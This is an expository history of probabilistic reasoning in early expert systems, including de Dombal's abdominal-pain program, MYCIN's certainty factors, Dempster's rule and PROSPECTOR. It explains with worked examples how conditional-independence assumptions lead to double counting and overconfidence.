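The probabilities in the last column average 79%. If they had been accurate, the program should have been right about seven times in nine, but it was right three times. Warner's own program had given the same results for these patients. Nine cases are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and Warner may have sent difficult ones. Still, the extra findings corrected none of the six errors, and in four cases made the program more certain of the wrong disease. One would expect this if many later findings repeated information in the earlier ones, although wrong percentages could have the same effect.

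Warner and colleagues had also noticed that using more findings did not always improve the diagnosis. Five complaints, including easy fatigue and orthopnoea, seemed to make it worse as often as better. The team attributed this to the difficulty of judging the complaints and to poor figures for how common they were. The revised program dropped most subjective complaints.

Overconfidence matters more for Gorry's program than for Warner's, because Gorry's program used the size of the probabilities as well as their order. For the third patient, it requested one further test, reached 96% for the wrong disease and stopped. In a simulated tumour case, it chose a diagnosis with a probability of 24% over one with 76% because Gorry had set a much larger penalty for missing the less likely tumour, so the quality of the choice depended on the accuracy of both percentages.

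### Acute abdominal pain

The most impressive results came from Leeds, where the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It chose among seven diagnoses: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer, diverticular disease and "non-specific" pain, meaning doctors found no cause that needed surgery. The program compared the patient's symptoms and signs with a database of figures for these conditions.

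The trial covered 304 emergency patients admitted to one surgical unit in 1971. The program used information that a registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, collected on first seeing each patient. The researchers kept its answers from the medical team, and in most cases an operation later established the diagnosis.

The program was right in 279 of 304 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, the registrars in 77.0%, and the most junior doctors in 72.2% of the cases they diagnosed. The senior doctors had the advantage of often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. Of the program's 25 failures, eight involved patients whose condition was not on its list, and in two others the doctors could not agree on what to enter. Without those ten cases, the program made 15 errors among 294 patients.

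The doctors mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis 27 times, and more than 20 patients had unnecessary surgery. They also delayed surgery for six patients with appendicitis by more than eight hours. Following the program would have led to six unnecessary operations and no such delays.

The Leeds results also show less sign of overconfidence. On average, the program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 84.7%. If it had always given its top diagnosis a probability of 100%, that average would have been 91.8%, the same as its accuracy, so it must often have given its top diagnosis a lower probability.

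As the Leeds trial grew to 552 patients, the program's accuracy stayed at 91.5%, compared with 81.2% for the senior doctors. The doctors also improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose after it ended. In a later trial at several hospitals, the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and unnecessary operations fell by almost half. These improvements show that the system was useful, but some may have come from asking doctors to record symptoms carefully on a standard form.

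These results do not show that abdominal symptoms are conditionally independent. The trials compared simple Bayes with doctors, who also combine evidence imperfectly, not with a calculation that allowed for dependence. A program counts as accurate if it ranks the right disease first, and inflated probabilities often leave the ranking unchanged.

Researchers knew about the problem by the mid-1970s. Bouckaert (1974) compared diagnoses made with and without the independence assumption, using nine physical signs in 86 patients with goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Herzig (1976) used simulated patients to study how dependent findings affect accuracy.

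### From one clinic to general medicine

The successful programs did not lead to general ones. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, which describes a program for all of internal medicine, notes that no program for a limited field, such as the Leeds program, had been successfully adapted for wider use.

The one-disease assumption is fairly safe in a clinic that sees a narrow range of cases. Szolovits (1995), in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, notes that two unrelated acute illnesses rarely strike at the same time, so the assumption does little harm in an emergency ward. Chronic illnesses last for years and often accumulate, so a general program would regularly have to diagnose patients with several diseases. Warner's remedy of listing combinations of diseases soon becomes impractical, because 2,000 diseases form about two million pairs.

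The list of diseases must also be complete. In Leeds, fewer than 3% of patients had a condition outside the seven categories, because the study admitted only people with recent abdominal pain. A general program receives patients with any complaint. If the true disease is missing from its list, simple Bayes still divides the whole probability among the listed diseases. Szolovits observes that adding "other" as a hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to say how common "other" is or which symptoms it should produce.

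Prior probabilities also change from one group of patients to another, sometimes within a single clinic. In Warner's figures, 10% of referred patients had a normal heart. In 128 examinations that Toronto and colleagues analysed, the actual share was 32%. Using the old figure therefore understated the starting odds of a normal heart by a factor of about four. Family doctors see even fewer serious heart defects, so the same program would need new priors for their patients.

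Conditional independence also becomes harder to defend as the range of diseases grows. Many diseases can lead to heart failure, which causes breathlessness, swollen ankles and an enlarged liver. Among patients with any one of these diseases, some have heart failure and others do not, so the three findings tend to appear together. A program that represents only the diseases and the findings counts them as three separate pieces of evidence.

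Warner's group in Utah met this problem when it built Iliad, a program that eventually covered more than 2,000 diagnoses and 9,000 findings. Li, Haug and Warner (1994) report in *Automated Transformation of Probabilistic Knowledge for a Medical Diagnostic System* that conditional independence "seldom held true" for all the findings of a disease. The builders therefore added intermediate conditions, which combined related findings into one piece of evidence. When dependent findings did not form a recognisable condition, Iliad used only the most informative one, which prevented double counting but lost any information the others could have added.

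Iliad dropped the requirement that a patient have only one disease and calculated a probability for each disease separately. This amounted to assuming that the diseases were independent, which was also false. Li and colleagues blame that assumption for making the probabilities overconfident and poor at distinguishing between diseases.

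## Did MYCIN avoid the assumption by giving up probability?

MYCIN was an influential medical expert system that Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s. It identified the bacteria likely to be causing a blood infection or meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain, and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN used separate if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and later about 500, rather than one large table of percentages like Warner's program. A rule might identify an organism as *Staphylococcus* from its response to a staining test and its growth in clumps. Nearly every rule carried a number called a certainty factor, which Shortliffe and Buchanan presented in 1975 as an alternative to probability. Certainty factors also required independence assumptions, some of them stronger than those of simple Bayes.

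### Why Shortliffe and Buchanan rejected Bayes' theorem

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team first planned to turn these phrases into probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem.

The team gave up this plan partly because simple Bayes assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true and that findings are conditionally independent. According to Heckerman, the team designed certainty factors to avoid both assumptions. They also had too few figures for Bayes' theorem, which requires prior probabilities and two further numbers for each finding. Some of the team preferred to ask specialists for a single number per rule. They defended leaving out the priors by pointing out that when many organisms could be responsible, and nothing else is known,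 each has a small prior.

The team also thought that probability misrepresented what doctors meant. Suppose a doctor says that a laboratory result supports *Staphylococcus* to degree 0.7. If 0.7 is a probability, then the probability of "not *Staphylococcus*" must be 0.3. But the doctor would not agree that the same result is partly evidence against the organism. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, list the need to avoid this implication among the requirements that shaped the certainty factor.

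The doctor is right, but the point does not contradict classical probability. In the first imaginary town, a fever raises the probability of disease from 10% to 31%. It therefore lowers the probability of no disease from 90% to 69%, so the fever is not evidence of health, even though the patient is still more likely not to have the disease. The objection works only against someone who treats the probability after the evidence as a measure of how much the evidence contributed.

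### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined their measures in terms of probabilities, although they did not expect anyone to calculate them that way. If evidence e makes hypothesis h more probable, the measure of belief is

MB = [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)].

This is the share of the distance from the prior probability to certainty that the evidence covers. The fever in the first town has an MB of (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.23. If the evidence makes h less probable, the measure of disbelief is the share of the distance down to zero:

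MD = [P(h) − P(h | e)] / P(h).

The certainty factor is MB − MD. It ranges from −1, when the evidence disproves the hypothesis, to 1, when the evidence proves it, and is 0 when the evidence has no bearing on it. For a single piece of evidence, either MB or MD is zero.

MYCIN combined the factors with these rules, where x and y are the factors being combined:

| Situation | Combined factor |
|---|---|
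| Two rules favour the same hypothesis | x + y − xy |
| Two rules count against it | x + y + xy |
| One rule favours it and one counts against it | (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of the two sizes) |
| The conclusion of one rule is the evidence for the next | xy, or 0 if the factor for the first conclusion is negative |
| A rule requires two conditions together | the smaller factor stands for the pair |
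| A rule requires either of two conditions | the larger factor stands for the pair |

Bill van Melle introduced the formula for mixed evidence in about 1977. Before then, MYCIN subtracted the total disbelief from the total belief. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe a hypothesis with eight or nine rules in its favour and a combined belief of 0.999. One contrary rule with a disbelief of 0.8 would cut the certainty factor to 0.199. MYCIN ignored factors of 0.2 or less, so a single finding could cancel all the others, and this occasionally led to wrong conclusions. The new formula gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995.

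Heckerman illustrates the rules with Mr Holmes's burglar alarm. The neighbour who telephones, Dr Watson, is a practical joker, so the rule from his call to the alarm has a factor of only 0.5. The second neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, sometimes drinks but is more reliable, and the rule for her report has a factor of 0.9. If both say that the alarm is ringing, the factor for the alarm is

0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95.

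A third rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99, so the factor for a burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94. The calculation uses no priors and no explicit assumption of independence.

### Adams finds probability inside the scheme

In 1976 Adams showed that much of this arithmetic follows from classical probability with independence assumed. The proof for favourable evidence is short. By definition, 1 − MB equals P(not h | e) / P(not h), which by Bayes' theorem equals P(e | not h) / P(e). Now let e consist of two findings. If they are independent among people for whom h is false, the top of the fraction splits into a product. If they are also independent in the whole population, so does the bottom. Then

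1 − MB(both) = (1 − MB1) × (1 − MB2),

and multiplying out the right side gives MYCIN's rule, x + y − xy. The rule for unfavourable evidence follows in the same way from independence in the whole population and among people for whom h is true.

Simple Bayes does not assume that symptoms are independent in the whole population, an assumption that is almost always false for symptoms of the same disease. In the first town, fever has an MB of 0.23 and cough an MB of 0.17. MYCIN's rule combines these to 0.36, which corresponds to a 42% probability of disease in a patient with both symptoms. Simple Bayes gives the correct figure, 57%. In the second town, where a cold causes both symptoms together, MYCIN's rule again gives 42%, but the correct figure is 21%.

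Adams then proved a theorem about what these assumptions imply. If two findings are independent in the whole population and also among people with h, then

P(h | e1) × P(h | e2) = P(h | e1 and e2) × P(h).

Suppose the first finding is conclusive, so that everyone who has it has the disease. Then P(h | e1) and P(h | e1 and e2) are both 1, which leaves P(h | e2) = P(h). Any finding that is independent of a conclusive one in this sense therefore has no diagnostic value, even in patients without the conclusive finding.

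The theorem also limits weaker evidence. Adams takes a hypothesis with a prior of 1/11 and a first finding with an MB of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8/11. With this prior, a finding multiplies the probability by 1 + 10 × MB, so the first finding multiplies it by 8. The probability after both findings cannot exceed 1, so if the second finding's MB is MB2, 8 × (1 + 10 × MB2) can be at most 11, and MB2 can be at most 0.0375. (Adams prints 0.035.) On its own, a finding with an MB of 0.0375 would raise the probability only from 9.1% to 12.5%. MYCIN's specialists chose each number without this limit, and Adams pointed out that Shortliffe and Buchanan had not mentioned the problem.

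The restriction is even tighter if a program has rules for both the presence and the absence of two findings, because it then needs the assumptions for both favourable and unfavourable evidence. The findings must be independent in the whole population, among people with the disease, and among people without it. But if each finding is more common among people with the disease, and the two are independent within each group, they must occur together more often than chance in the whole population, as fever and cough do in the first town. All three can therefore hold only if at least one of the findings is not evidence for or against the disease.

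Some of MYCIN's other rules have no such derivation. Adams found no natural set of assumptions that would justify the rule for chains. Adams also objected to MYCIN's use of its "smaller factor" rule for combinations of hypotheses, because two mutually exclusive hypotheses can't both be true, however strong the evidence for each.

### Ranking by the wrong quantity

MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses, and Adams showed that the ranking could be wrong. For example, evidence might raise the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first hypothesis then has a certainty factor of 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5, and the second has one of 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The second ranks higher although it is less probable.

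The certainty factor measures a change in belief, but hypotheses should be ranked by the resulting belief. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if all the hypotheses start with the same prior. Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted that this would matter if MYCIN had to name a single best diagnosis, but it reported a group of leading candidates. They also admitted that small priors were a reasonable assumption for the identity of an organism but not for yes/no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

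The same confusion affected the numbers that went into the program. The 1975 paper had observed that when a prior is close to zero, the certainty factor is close to P(h | e). According to *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 1985), MYCIN's builders therefore ended up asking specialists how strongly they believed the hypothesis given the evidence, and the program then combined the answers as if they were changes in belief. Horvitz and Heckerman found the same mistake in INTERNIST-I, which added scores from 0 to 5 that doctors had given as something like posterior probabilities.

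Even the official definition of the certainty factor did not suit a program that attached one fixed number to each rule. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 1% and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 99. The finding raises the probability to 50%, which is a certainty factor of about 0.5. But if other evidence has already brought the probability to 50%, the same finding raises it to 99%, a factor of 0.98. The certainty factor nearly doubles even though the strength of the finding, as measured by its likelihood ratio, is the same.

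### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1986) replaced the definition of certainty factors but kept the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted them to have. The order of the evidence should not matter, a factor of 0 should change nothing, and equal factors for and against a hypothesis should cancel. Most importantly, a rule should have the same effect whatever other evidence is already known.

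The original definition fails the first of these tests. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 40%, and two rules have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. Applying the favourable rule first gives 82% and then 41%. Applying the unfavourable rule first gives 20% and then 76%.

Heckerman proved that any measure that has all the required properties and depends only on the probabilities before and after the evidence must be a likelihood ratio on a different scale. There are infinitely many such scales, and one gives exactly the formulas that MYCIN used to combine rules about the same hypothesis, though not its rule for chains. If L is the likelihood ratio, the certainty factor on this scale is 1 − 1/L for favourable evidence and L − 1 for unfavourable evidence.

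On this scale, Watson's factor of 0.5 is a likelihood ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's factor of 0.9 is a ratio of 10. Bayes' theorem with conditional independence multiplies them to get 20, and 1 − 1/20 is 0.95, the factor that MYCIN's rule gives. The two methods agree for any two favourable factors, because 1 − x and 1 − y are the inverses of the two ratios, and MYCIN's formula x + y − xy equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). They also agree when van Melle's formula is used for mixed evidence. A factor of 0.999 is a ratio of 1,000 and a factor of −0.8 is a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, which corresponds to 0.995. Van Melle had changed the formula because the old one behaved badly, and the new one was equivalent to Bayes' theorem with conditional independence.

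The translation also shows that MYCIN left out the prior probability. If the alarm has a 1% prior probability of ringing, a ratio of 20 raises the odds from 1/99 to 20/99, which is a probability of 17%. The same ratio would give 95% only if the prior were 50%.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the neighbours' reports are conditionally independent both when the alarm is ringing and when it is not. The rule for chains also requires the calls to be independent of a burglary once Holmes knows whether the alarm is ringing. Both assumptions are reasonable in this story. Even so, the rule for chains is exact only if a burglary always sets off the alarm. In that case a silent alarm would rule out a burglary, but under MYCIN's rule, evidence that the alarm is silent has no effect on belief in a burglary.

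Heckerman's interpretation removes the need for independence in the whole population, but with more than two hypotheses it still assumes more than simple Bayes does. Heckerman and Horvitz (1988), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, show this with three equally likely urns. Urn 1 holds equal numbers of white and black balls, urn 2 holds only white balls, and urn 3 holds only black balls. Someone draws balls from one urn, replacing each before drawing the next. For any given urn the draws are independent, as simple Bayes requires.

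MYCIN also requires the draws to be independent given that the urn is *not* urn 1. In that case it is urn 2 or urn 3, and the first ball is black with probability 1/2. But if the first ball is white, the urn must be urn 2, so the next ball cannot be black. A black ball should therefore have a factor of 0 when drawn first, because it is no evidence about urn 1, and a factor of 1 when drawn after a white ball, because it then proves that the urn is urn 1, so no single number is right for both cases. The same problem arose whenever MYCIN chose among several possible organisms.

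### The earthquake newscast

A rule-based system is easy to extend, since a specialist can add a rule without editing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz call this syntactic modularity and distinguish it from semantic modularity, which means that each rule remains correct whatever rules and facts are added. Logical rules have both properties. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, regardless of how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. Uncertain rules generally have syntactic modularity but not semantic modularity.

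An earthquake can also set off Holmes's alarm. In Heckerman's version of the story, Holmes remembers this and turns on the radio. One rule leads from a newscast about an earthquake to an earthquake, with a factor of 0.9998, and another from an earthquake to the alarm, with a factor of 0.95. If the newscast reports an earthquake, Holmes should think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

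MYCIN's rules do the reverse. The newscast supports the alarm with a factor of 0.9998 × 0.95, or about 0.95. Combined with the two calls, this raises the factor for the alarm from 0.95 to 0.997 and for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. The newscast alone would give a burglary a factor of 0.94, the same as the two calls together.

The error comes from applying the rule "if alarm, then burglary" regardless of why one believes the alarm sounded. Chaining the rules assumes that an earthquake and a burglary are conditionally independent given the alarm. But they are two causes of one effect, like the family's absence and the dog's bowel trouble in Charniak's example. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem. If there have been no calls, news of an earthquake should leave Holmes's belief in a burglary unchanged, but the new rule would lower it.

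Heckerman concludes that an accurate set of rules would need a separate rule for every combination of observations. Three yes/no observations, such as two calls and a newscast, require eight rules, and twenty require more than a million. The independence assumption was supposed to make such a table of combinations unnecessary.

Members of the MYCIN team had argued about the same problem in February 1976, in electronic messages that Buchanan and Shortliffe reprint. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, had given many of them factors as small as 0.05, expecting several weak findings to add up to more than the 0.2 threshold. Bill Clancey objected that nobody could give a fact "a weighting that is independent of the entire context", and preferred larger rules that described several findings together. Yu replied that the findings were in separate rules because they were independent.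 He had earlier argued that combining them would take far more rules.

When the factors are small, double counting can push a conclusion over the threshold. Five rules with a factor of 0.05 combine to 0.23, which MYCIN would act on. If two of the five describe the same fact, there are only four pieces of evidence, which combine to 0.19, and MYCIN would ignore that.

### Dempster's rule has the same requirement

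In the early 1980s, Gordon and Shortliffe proposed replacing MYCIN's formulas with Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. It lets a program assign belief to a set of hypotheses without dividing that belief among them. If a test supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6, the other 0.4 stays uncommitted, and none of it counts as evidence against those two diseases. This answers the objection that had helped turn Shortliffe and Buchanan against probability.

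To combine two pieces of evidence, Dempster's rule multiplies each portion of belief from the first by each portion from the second. The product goes to the hypotheses that the two portions have in common. If there are none, the rule discards the product and scales up the rest so that the total is 1. In Gordon and Shortliffe's example, two rules support the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, one to degree 0.4 and the other to degree 0.7. The uncommitted portions are 0.6 and 0.3, so 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, remains uncommitted, and the belief in *Pseudomonas* is 0.82. MYCIN's formula gives the same answer, and Gordon and Shortliffe point out that the formula is a special case of Dempster's rule when both pieces of evidence support a hypothesis or both oppose it.

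Gordon and Shortliffe require the pieces of evidence to be "distinct", but that is not enough to justify the multiplication. Suppose the two degrees of support are the chances that two witnesses are reliable, and that an unreliable witness's report is worthless. The 0.18 is the chance that both are unreliable, and it is correct only if one witness's reliability has no bearing on the other's. If the first witness is unreliable whenever the second is, the chance that both are unreliable is 0.3, and the belief should be 0.7. If they are never unreliable together, the belief should be 1.

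News reports that repeat one source are therefore as much a problem for Dempster's rule as for Bayes' theorem. Dempster's rule combines three reports with a reliability of 0.9 each to give 0.999, even if all three come from the same telephone call.

The two schemes differ when evidence conflicts. With equal support for and against a hypothesis, MYCIN's certainty factor is 0, the same as with no evidence, whereas Dempster's rule leaves some belief on each side. Both schemes still require independent sources of evidence.

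### Why MYCIN worked anyway

Despite these faults, MYCIN gave good advice. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists judge the treatments that MYCIN and nine human prescribers chose for ten meningitis cases. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments as acceptable, and Heckerman describes its performance as equal to that of experts. The study was blinded, so the specialists did not know which treatments came from the program. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), an earlier study of blood infections had been hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

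Adams thought that MYCIN escaped the theoretical problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Buchanan and Shortliffe add that a single rule often settled a conclusion, so MYCIN needed the formula for combining rules on only a few important questions. There was little risk of overcounting evidence when a conclusion rested on only one piece.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They ran the ten meningitis cases again after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the positive factors could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

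| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. The experiment did not directly test dependence between findings, but double counting causes errors by making numbers too large, and a program that tolerates such crude rounding can probably tolerate a fair amount of double counting.

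Much of this tolerance came from the fact that one antibiotic often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about the organism and still recommend the right drug. Adams warned that the method might not do as well in other fields, and Buchanan and Shortliffe agreed. By then builders of other systems had adopted it, and Heckerman describes it as the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. Heckerman and Shortliffe (1992) later set out the method's faults in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended one based openly on probability.

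## Could PROSPECTOR's independence assumptions all be true together?

PROSPECTOR was an expert system that helped geologists look for ore. Richard Duda, Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and colleagues built it in the 1970s at SRI International, a research institute in California. MYCIN's builders had tried to do without Bayes' theorem, but PROSPECTOR used it openly, with a specialist's estimates in place of statistics. *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976) explained that there were too few adequate samples to use statistics.

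The program's main users were geologists in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site. The program compared their observations with models of ore deposits, which Hart, Duda and Einaudi describe in *PROSPECTOR* (1978) as networks of inference rules. SRI credits the program with predicting a previously unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State.

PROSPECTOR's method assumed that pieces of evidence were independent given a hypothesis and also given its negation. In 1981 three researchers claimed to have proved that, with three or more competing hypotheses, under these assumptions no evidence could change any probability. The proof contained an error, but a weaker result still holds.

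### How a rule changed the odds

Each PROSPECTOR rule linked a piece of evidence E to a hypothesis H and had two likelihood ratios. The "logical sufficiency", P(E | H) / P(E | not H), multiplied the odds of H if E was present. The "logical necessity", P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H), multiplied them if E was absent. A MYCIN rule, by contrast, had no effect when its condition was false.

Suppose a deposit has a prior probability of 10%, and a certain altered rock appears at 80% of sites with the deposit and 20% of sites without it. The multipliers are then 4 and 1/4. Finding the rock raises the probability of the deposit to 31%, and confirming that the rock is absent lowers it to about 3%.

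But a geologist may be only 75% sure of having seen the rock. One solution is to draw a straight line between the probability of the deposit when the geologist is sure the rock is absent, 3%, and the probability when the geologist is sure it is present, 31%. If the specialist's numbers are all consistent, the rock occurs at 26% of sites, and the line gives the prior of 10% there. But the specialist estimates this rate separately and might put it at 50%. The program would then raise the probability of the deposit from 10% to 17% before anyone had learned anything.

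Duda and colleagues expected such inconsistencies in any collection of subjective statements and modified the method to cope with them. PROSPECTOR used two straight segments that met at the prior. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (1986), in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, give the formulas, in which P′ marks a probability after the geologist's answer:

P′(H) = P(H | not E) + [P(H) − P(H | not E)] × P′(E) / P(E), if P′(E) is at most P(E);

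P′(H) = P(H) + [P(H | E) − P(H)] × [P′(E) − P(E)] / [1 − P(E)], if P′(E) is larger.

A geologist who is 75% sure of the rock is halfway between the specialist's rate of 50% and certainty. The probability of the deposit is therefore halfway between 10% and 31%, or about 20%. The odds are then 2.3 times the prior odds, so the uncertain observation has an effective likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 4. When several rules supported the same hypothesis, PROSPECTOR multiplied the prior odds by all their effective ratios. The hypothesis could then serve as evidence for a further rule. AL/X, an expert system for oil rigs, used the same method.

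Grosof (1985), in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability*, notes that this multiplication requires independence both given H and given not H. Heckerman's version of certainty factors requires the same.

### Conditions joined by "and" or "or"

Some rules required several conditions together, and others required any one of several. For "and", PROSPECTOR took the smallest of the conditions' probabilities, and for "or" it took the largest. These formulas do not mention dependence, but Wise and Henrion (1985), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, show that they amount to assuming the greatest possible overlap between the conditions. If one condition has a probability of 60% and the other 40%, the possibilities are:

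| Assumption | Both true | At least one true |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap (PROSPECTOR) | 40% | 60% |
| Independence | 24% | 76% |
| Least possible overlap | 0% | 100% |

The figure of 40% is correct only if the less probable condition never occurs without the other. The error can grow with the number of conditions. If ten independent conditions each have a probability of 90%, the probability that all of them are true is about 35%, but PROSPECTOR's rule gives 90%. The rule also uses only the least probable condition, so raising the other condition in the table from 60% to 95% would leave the answer for "and" at 40%.

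PROSPECTOR therefore assumed that two observations overlapped as much as possible if a specialist put them in one rule, and that they were conditionally independent if the specialist put them in separate rules. Which assumption it made could depend on how the specialist phrased the rules rather than on any difference in the rocks.

### The 1981 proof and its error

Pednault, Zucker and Muresan considered three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true, such as the kinds of deposit a site might have. They applied both of PROSPECTOR's assumptions to every hypothesis and correctly derived that the pieces of evidence must also be independent outright, across all sites taken together. They then used a theorem Hussain had published in 1972, according to which, if pieces of evidence are independent both outright and given each hypothesis, each piece is equally probable under every hypothesis.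 Such evidence cannot change any probability, so they concluded that PROSPECTOR's assumptions ruled out updating altogether.

Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, found an algebraic error in Hussain's derivation and gave a counterexample with three equally likely hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. The first piece of evidence, like a coin toss, is true half the time whichever hypothesis holds. The second is true exactly when the first hypothesis is true. Because the first piece of evidence is independent of everything else, both assumptions hold for all three hypotheses. Yet observing the second piece raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 1/3 to 1.

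Glymour's example relies on eliminating hypotheses, and Glymour left open whether the 1981 claim might hold when every hypothesis stays possible. Johnson (1985) showed in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that it does not. In a counterexample that keeps the coin toss, the other piece of evidence has probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the three hypotheses. Observing it raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers that of the third to 1/6, without ruling out any hypothesis.

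In both examples one piece of evidence is worthless. Johnson found a case with four hypotheses in which both are useful. Here it is as a count of 24 equally likely sites:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E1 only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E2 only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/4. Observing E1 leaves 12 sites, of which two belong to H1 and four to H2, so H1 falls to 1/6 and H2 rises to 1/3. H3 and H4 have three sites each and stay at 1/4. Observing E2 instead lowers H3 to 1/6, raises H4 to 1/3, and leaves H1 and H2 at 1/4. After both observations, the probabilities of H1 through H4 are 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so each probability has changed only once.

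### What Johnson proved

If there are more than two exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and both independence assumptions hold for all of them, then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

The proof for two pieces of evidence uses a for P(E1), b for P(E2) and c for P(E1 and E2). For a hypothesis H, h is the prior probability, p is P(E1 | H) and q is P(E2 | H). Evidence cannot change a prior of 0 or 1, so the proof assumes that 0 < h < 1.

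Independence given H makes the probability of E1, E2 and H together equal to pqh. Subtracting this from c leaves the probability that E1 and E2 occur without H. Independence given not H then means that

(c − pqh)(1 − h) = (a − ph)(b − qh).

Multiply out both sides and cancel the term pqh², which appears on each:

c(1 − h) − pqh = ab − aqh − bph.

There is one such equation for each of the n hypotheses. Add them all up. Because exactly one hypothesis is true, the values of h add up to 1, those of ph to a, those of qh to b, and those of pqh to c. The left side becomes (n − 1)c − c and the right side becomes nab − ab − ab, so

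(n − 2)c = (n − 2)ab.

If n is more than 2, then c = ab, and the two pieces of evidence are independent outright. Pednault, Zucker and Muresan had reached this point too. But instead of turning to Hussain's theorem, Johnson put ab in place of c in the equation for a single hypothesis. Rearranging and dividing by h gives

(a − p)(b − q) = 0.

One of the two brackets must be zero. If a = p, then E1 is as probable under H as it is in general, so observing it does not change the probability of H. If b = q, the same is true of E2. Which bracket is zero can differ between hypotheses, as in the example with four hypotheses. With more than two pieces of evidence, the argument applies to every pair, so at most one of them can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

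If n = 2, both sides of the equation with n − 2 are zero and the proof cannot continue. So PROSPECTOR's assumptions can all be true together for a single yes/no question, such as whether a site has a certain deposit, however many findings bear on it. Johnson points out that Duda and colleagues had stated the assumptions for this case, and calls it "clearly a mistake" to apply both to a longer list of exclusive hypotheses. With such a list, a specialist who writes two informative rules for the same hypothesis contradicts the assumptions.

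The restriction does not apply to hypotheses that can be true at the same time. If a site can have two kinds of deposit, or if the program evaluates each kind separately without requiring exactly one to be present, the sums in the proof above no longer hold.

### Two instruments

Johnson thought that independence given each hypothesis was often justified, at least as an approximation, but that independence given its negation was much less plausible. In Johnson's example, two instruments with independent errors measure the same quantity. Once we know the true value, knowing one reading doesn't help us predict the other. But if we know only that the true value is *not* some particular number, the readings are still strongly related, because both depend on the true value.

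An example with invented figures shows how much harm this does. Suppose the quantity is equally likely to be low, medium or high. Each instrument gives the right answer 80% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 10% of the time. The evidence is that a reading is not "low", which has a probability of 90% if the quantity is medium or high, and 20% if it is low.

Now take the hypothesis that the quantity is medium. If it is false, the quantity is low or high, and a reading is not "low" with probability 55%, the average of 20% and 90%. Independence would make two such readings occur together 30% of the time. The true figure is the average of 4% and 81%, or about 43%. PROSPECTOR's multiplication uses a ratio of 90/55 for every reading, with these results:

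| Readings, none of them "low" | Correct probability of medium | Probability by multiplying the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 49% | 57% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% |

By symmetry, the figures for "high" are the same. After ten readings the method assigns a probability of 99% to "medium" and 99% to "high", although the quantity cannot be both. The readings rule out "low" but do not distinguish between the other two values, and the method counts each new reading as further evidence for both.

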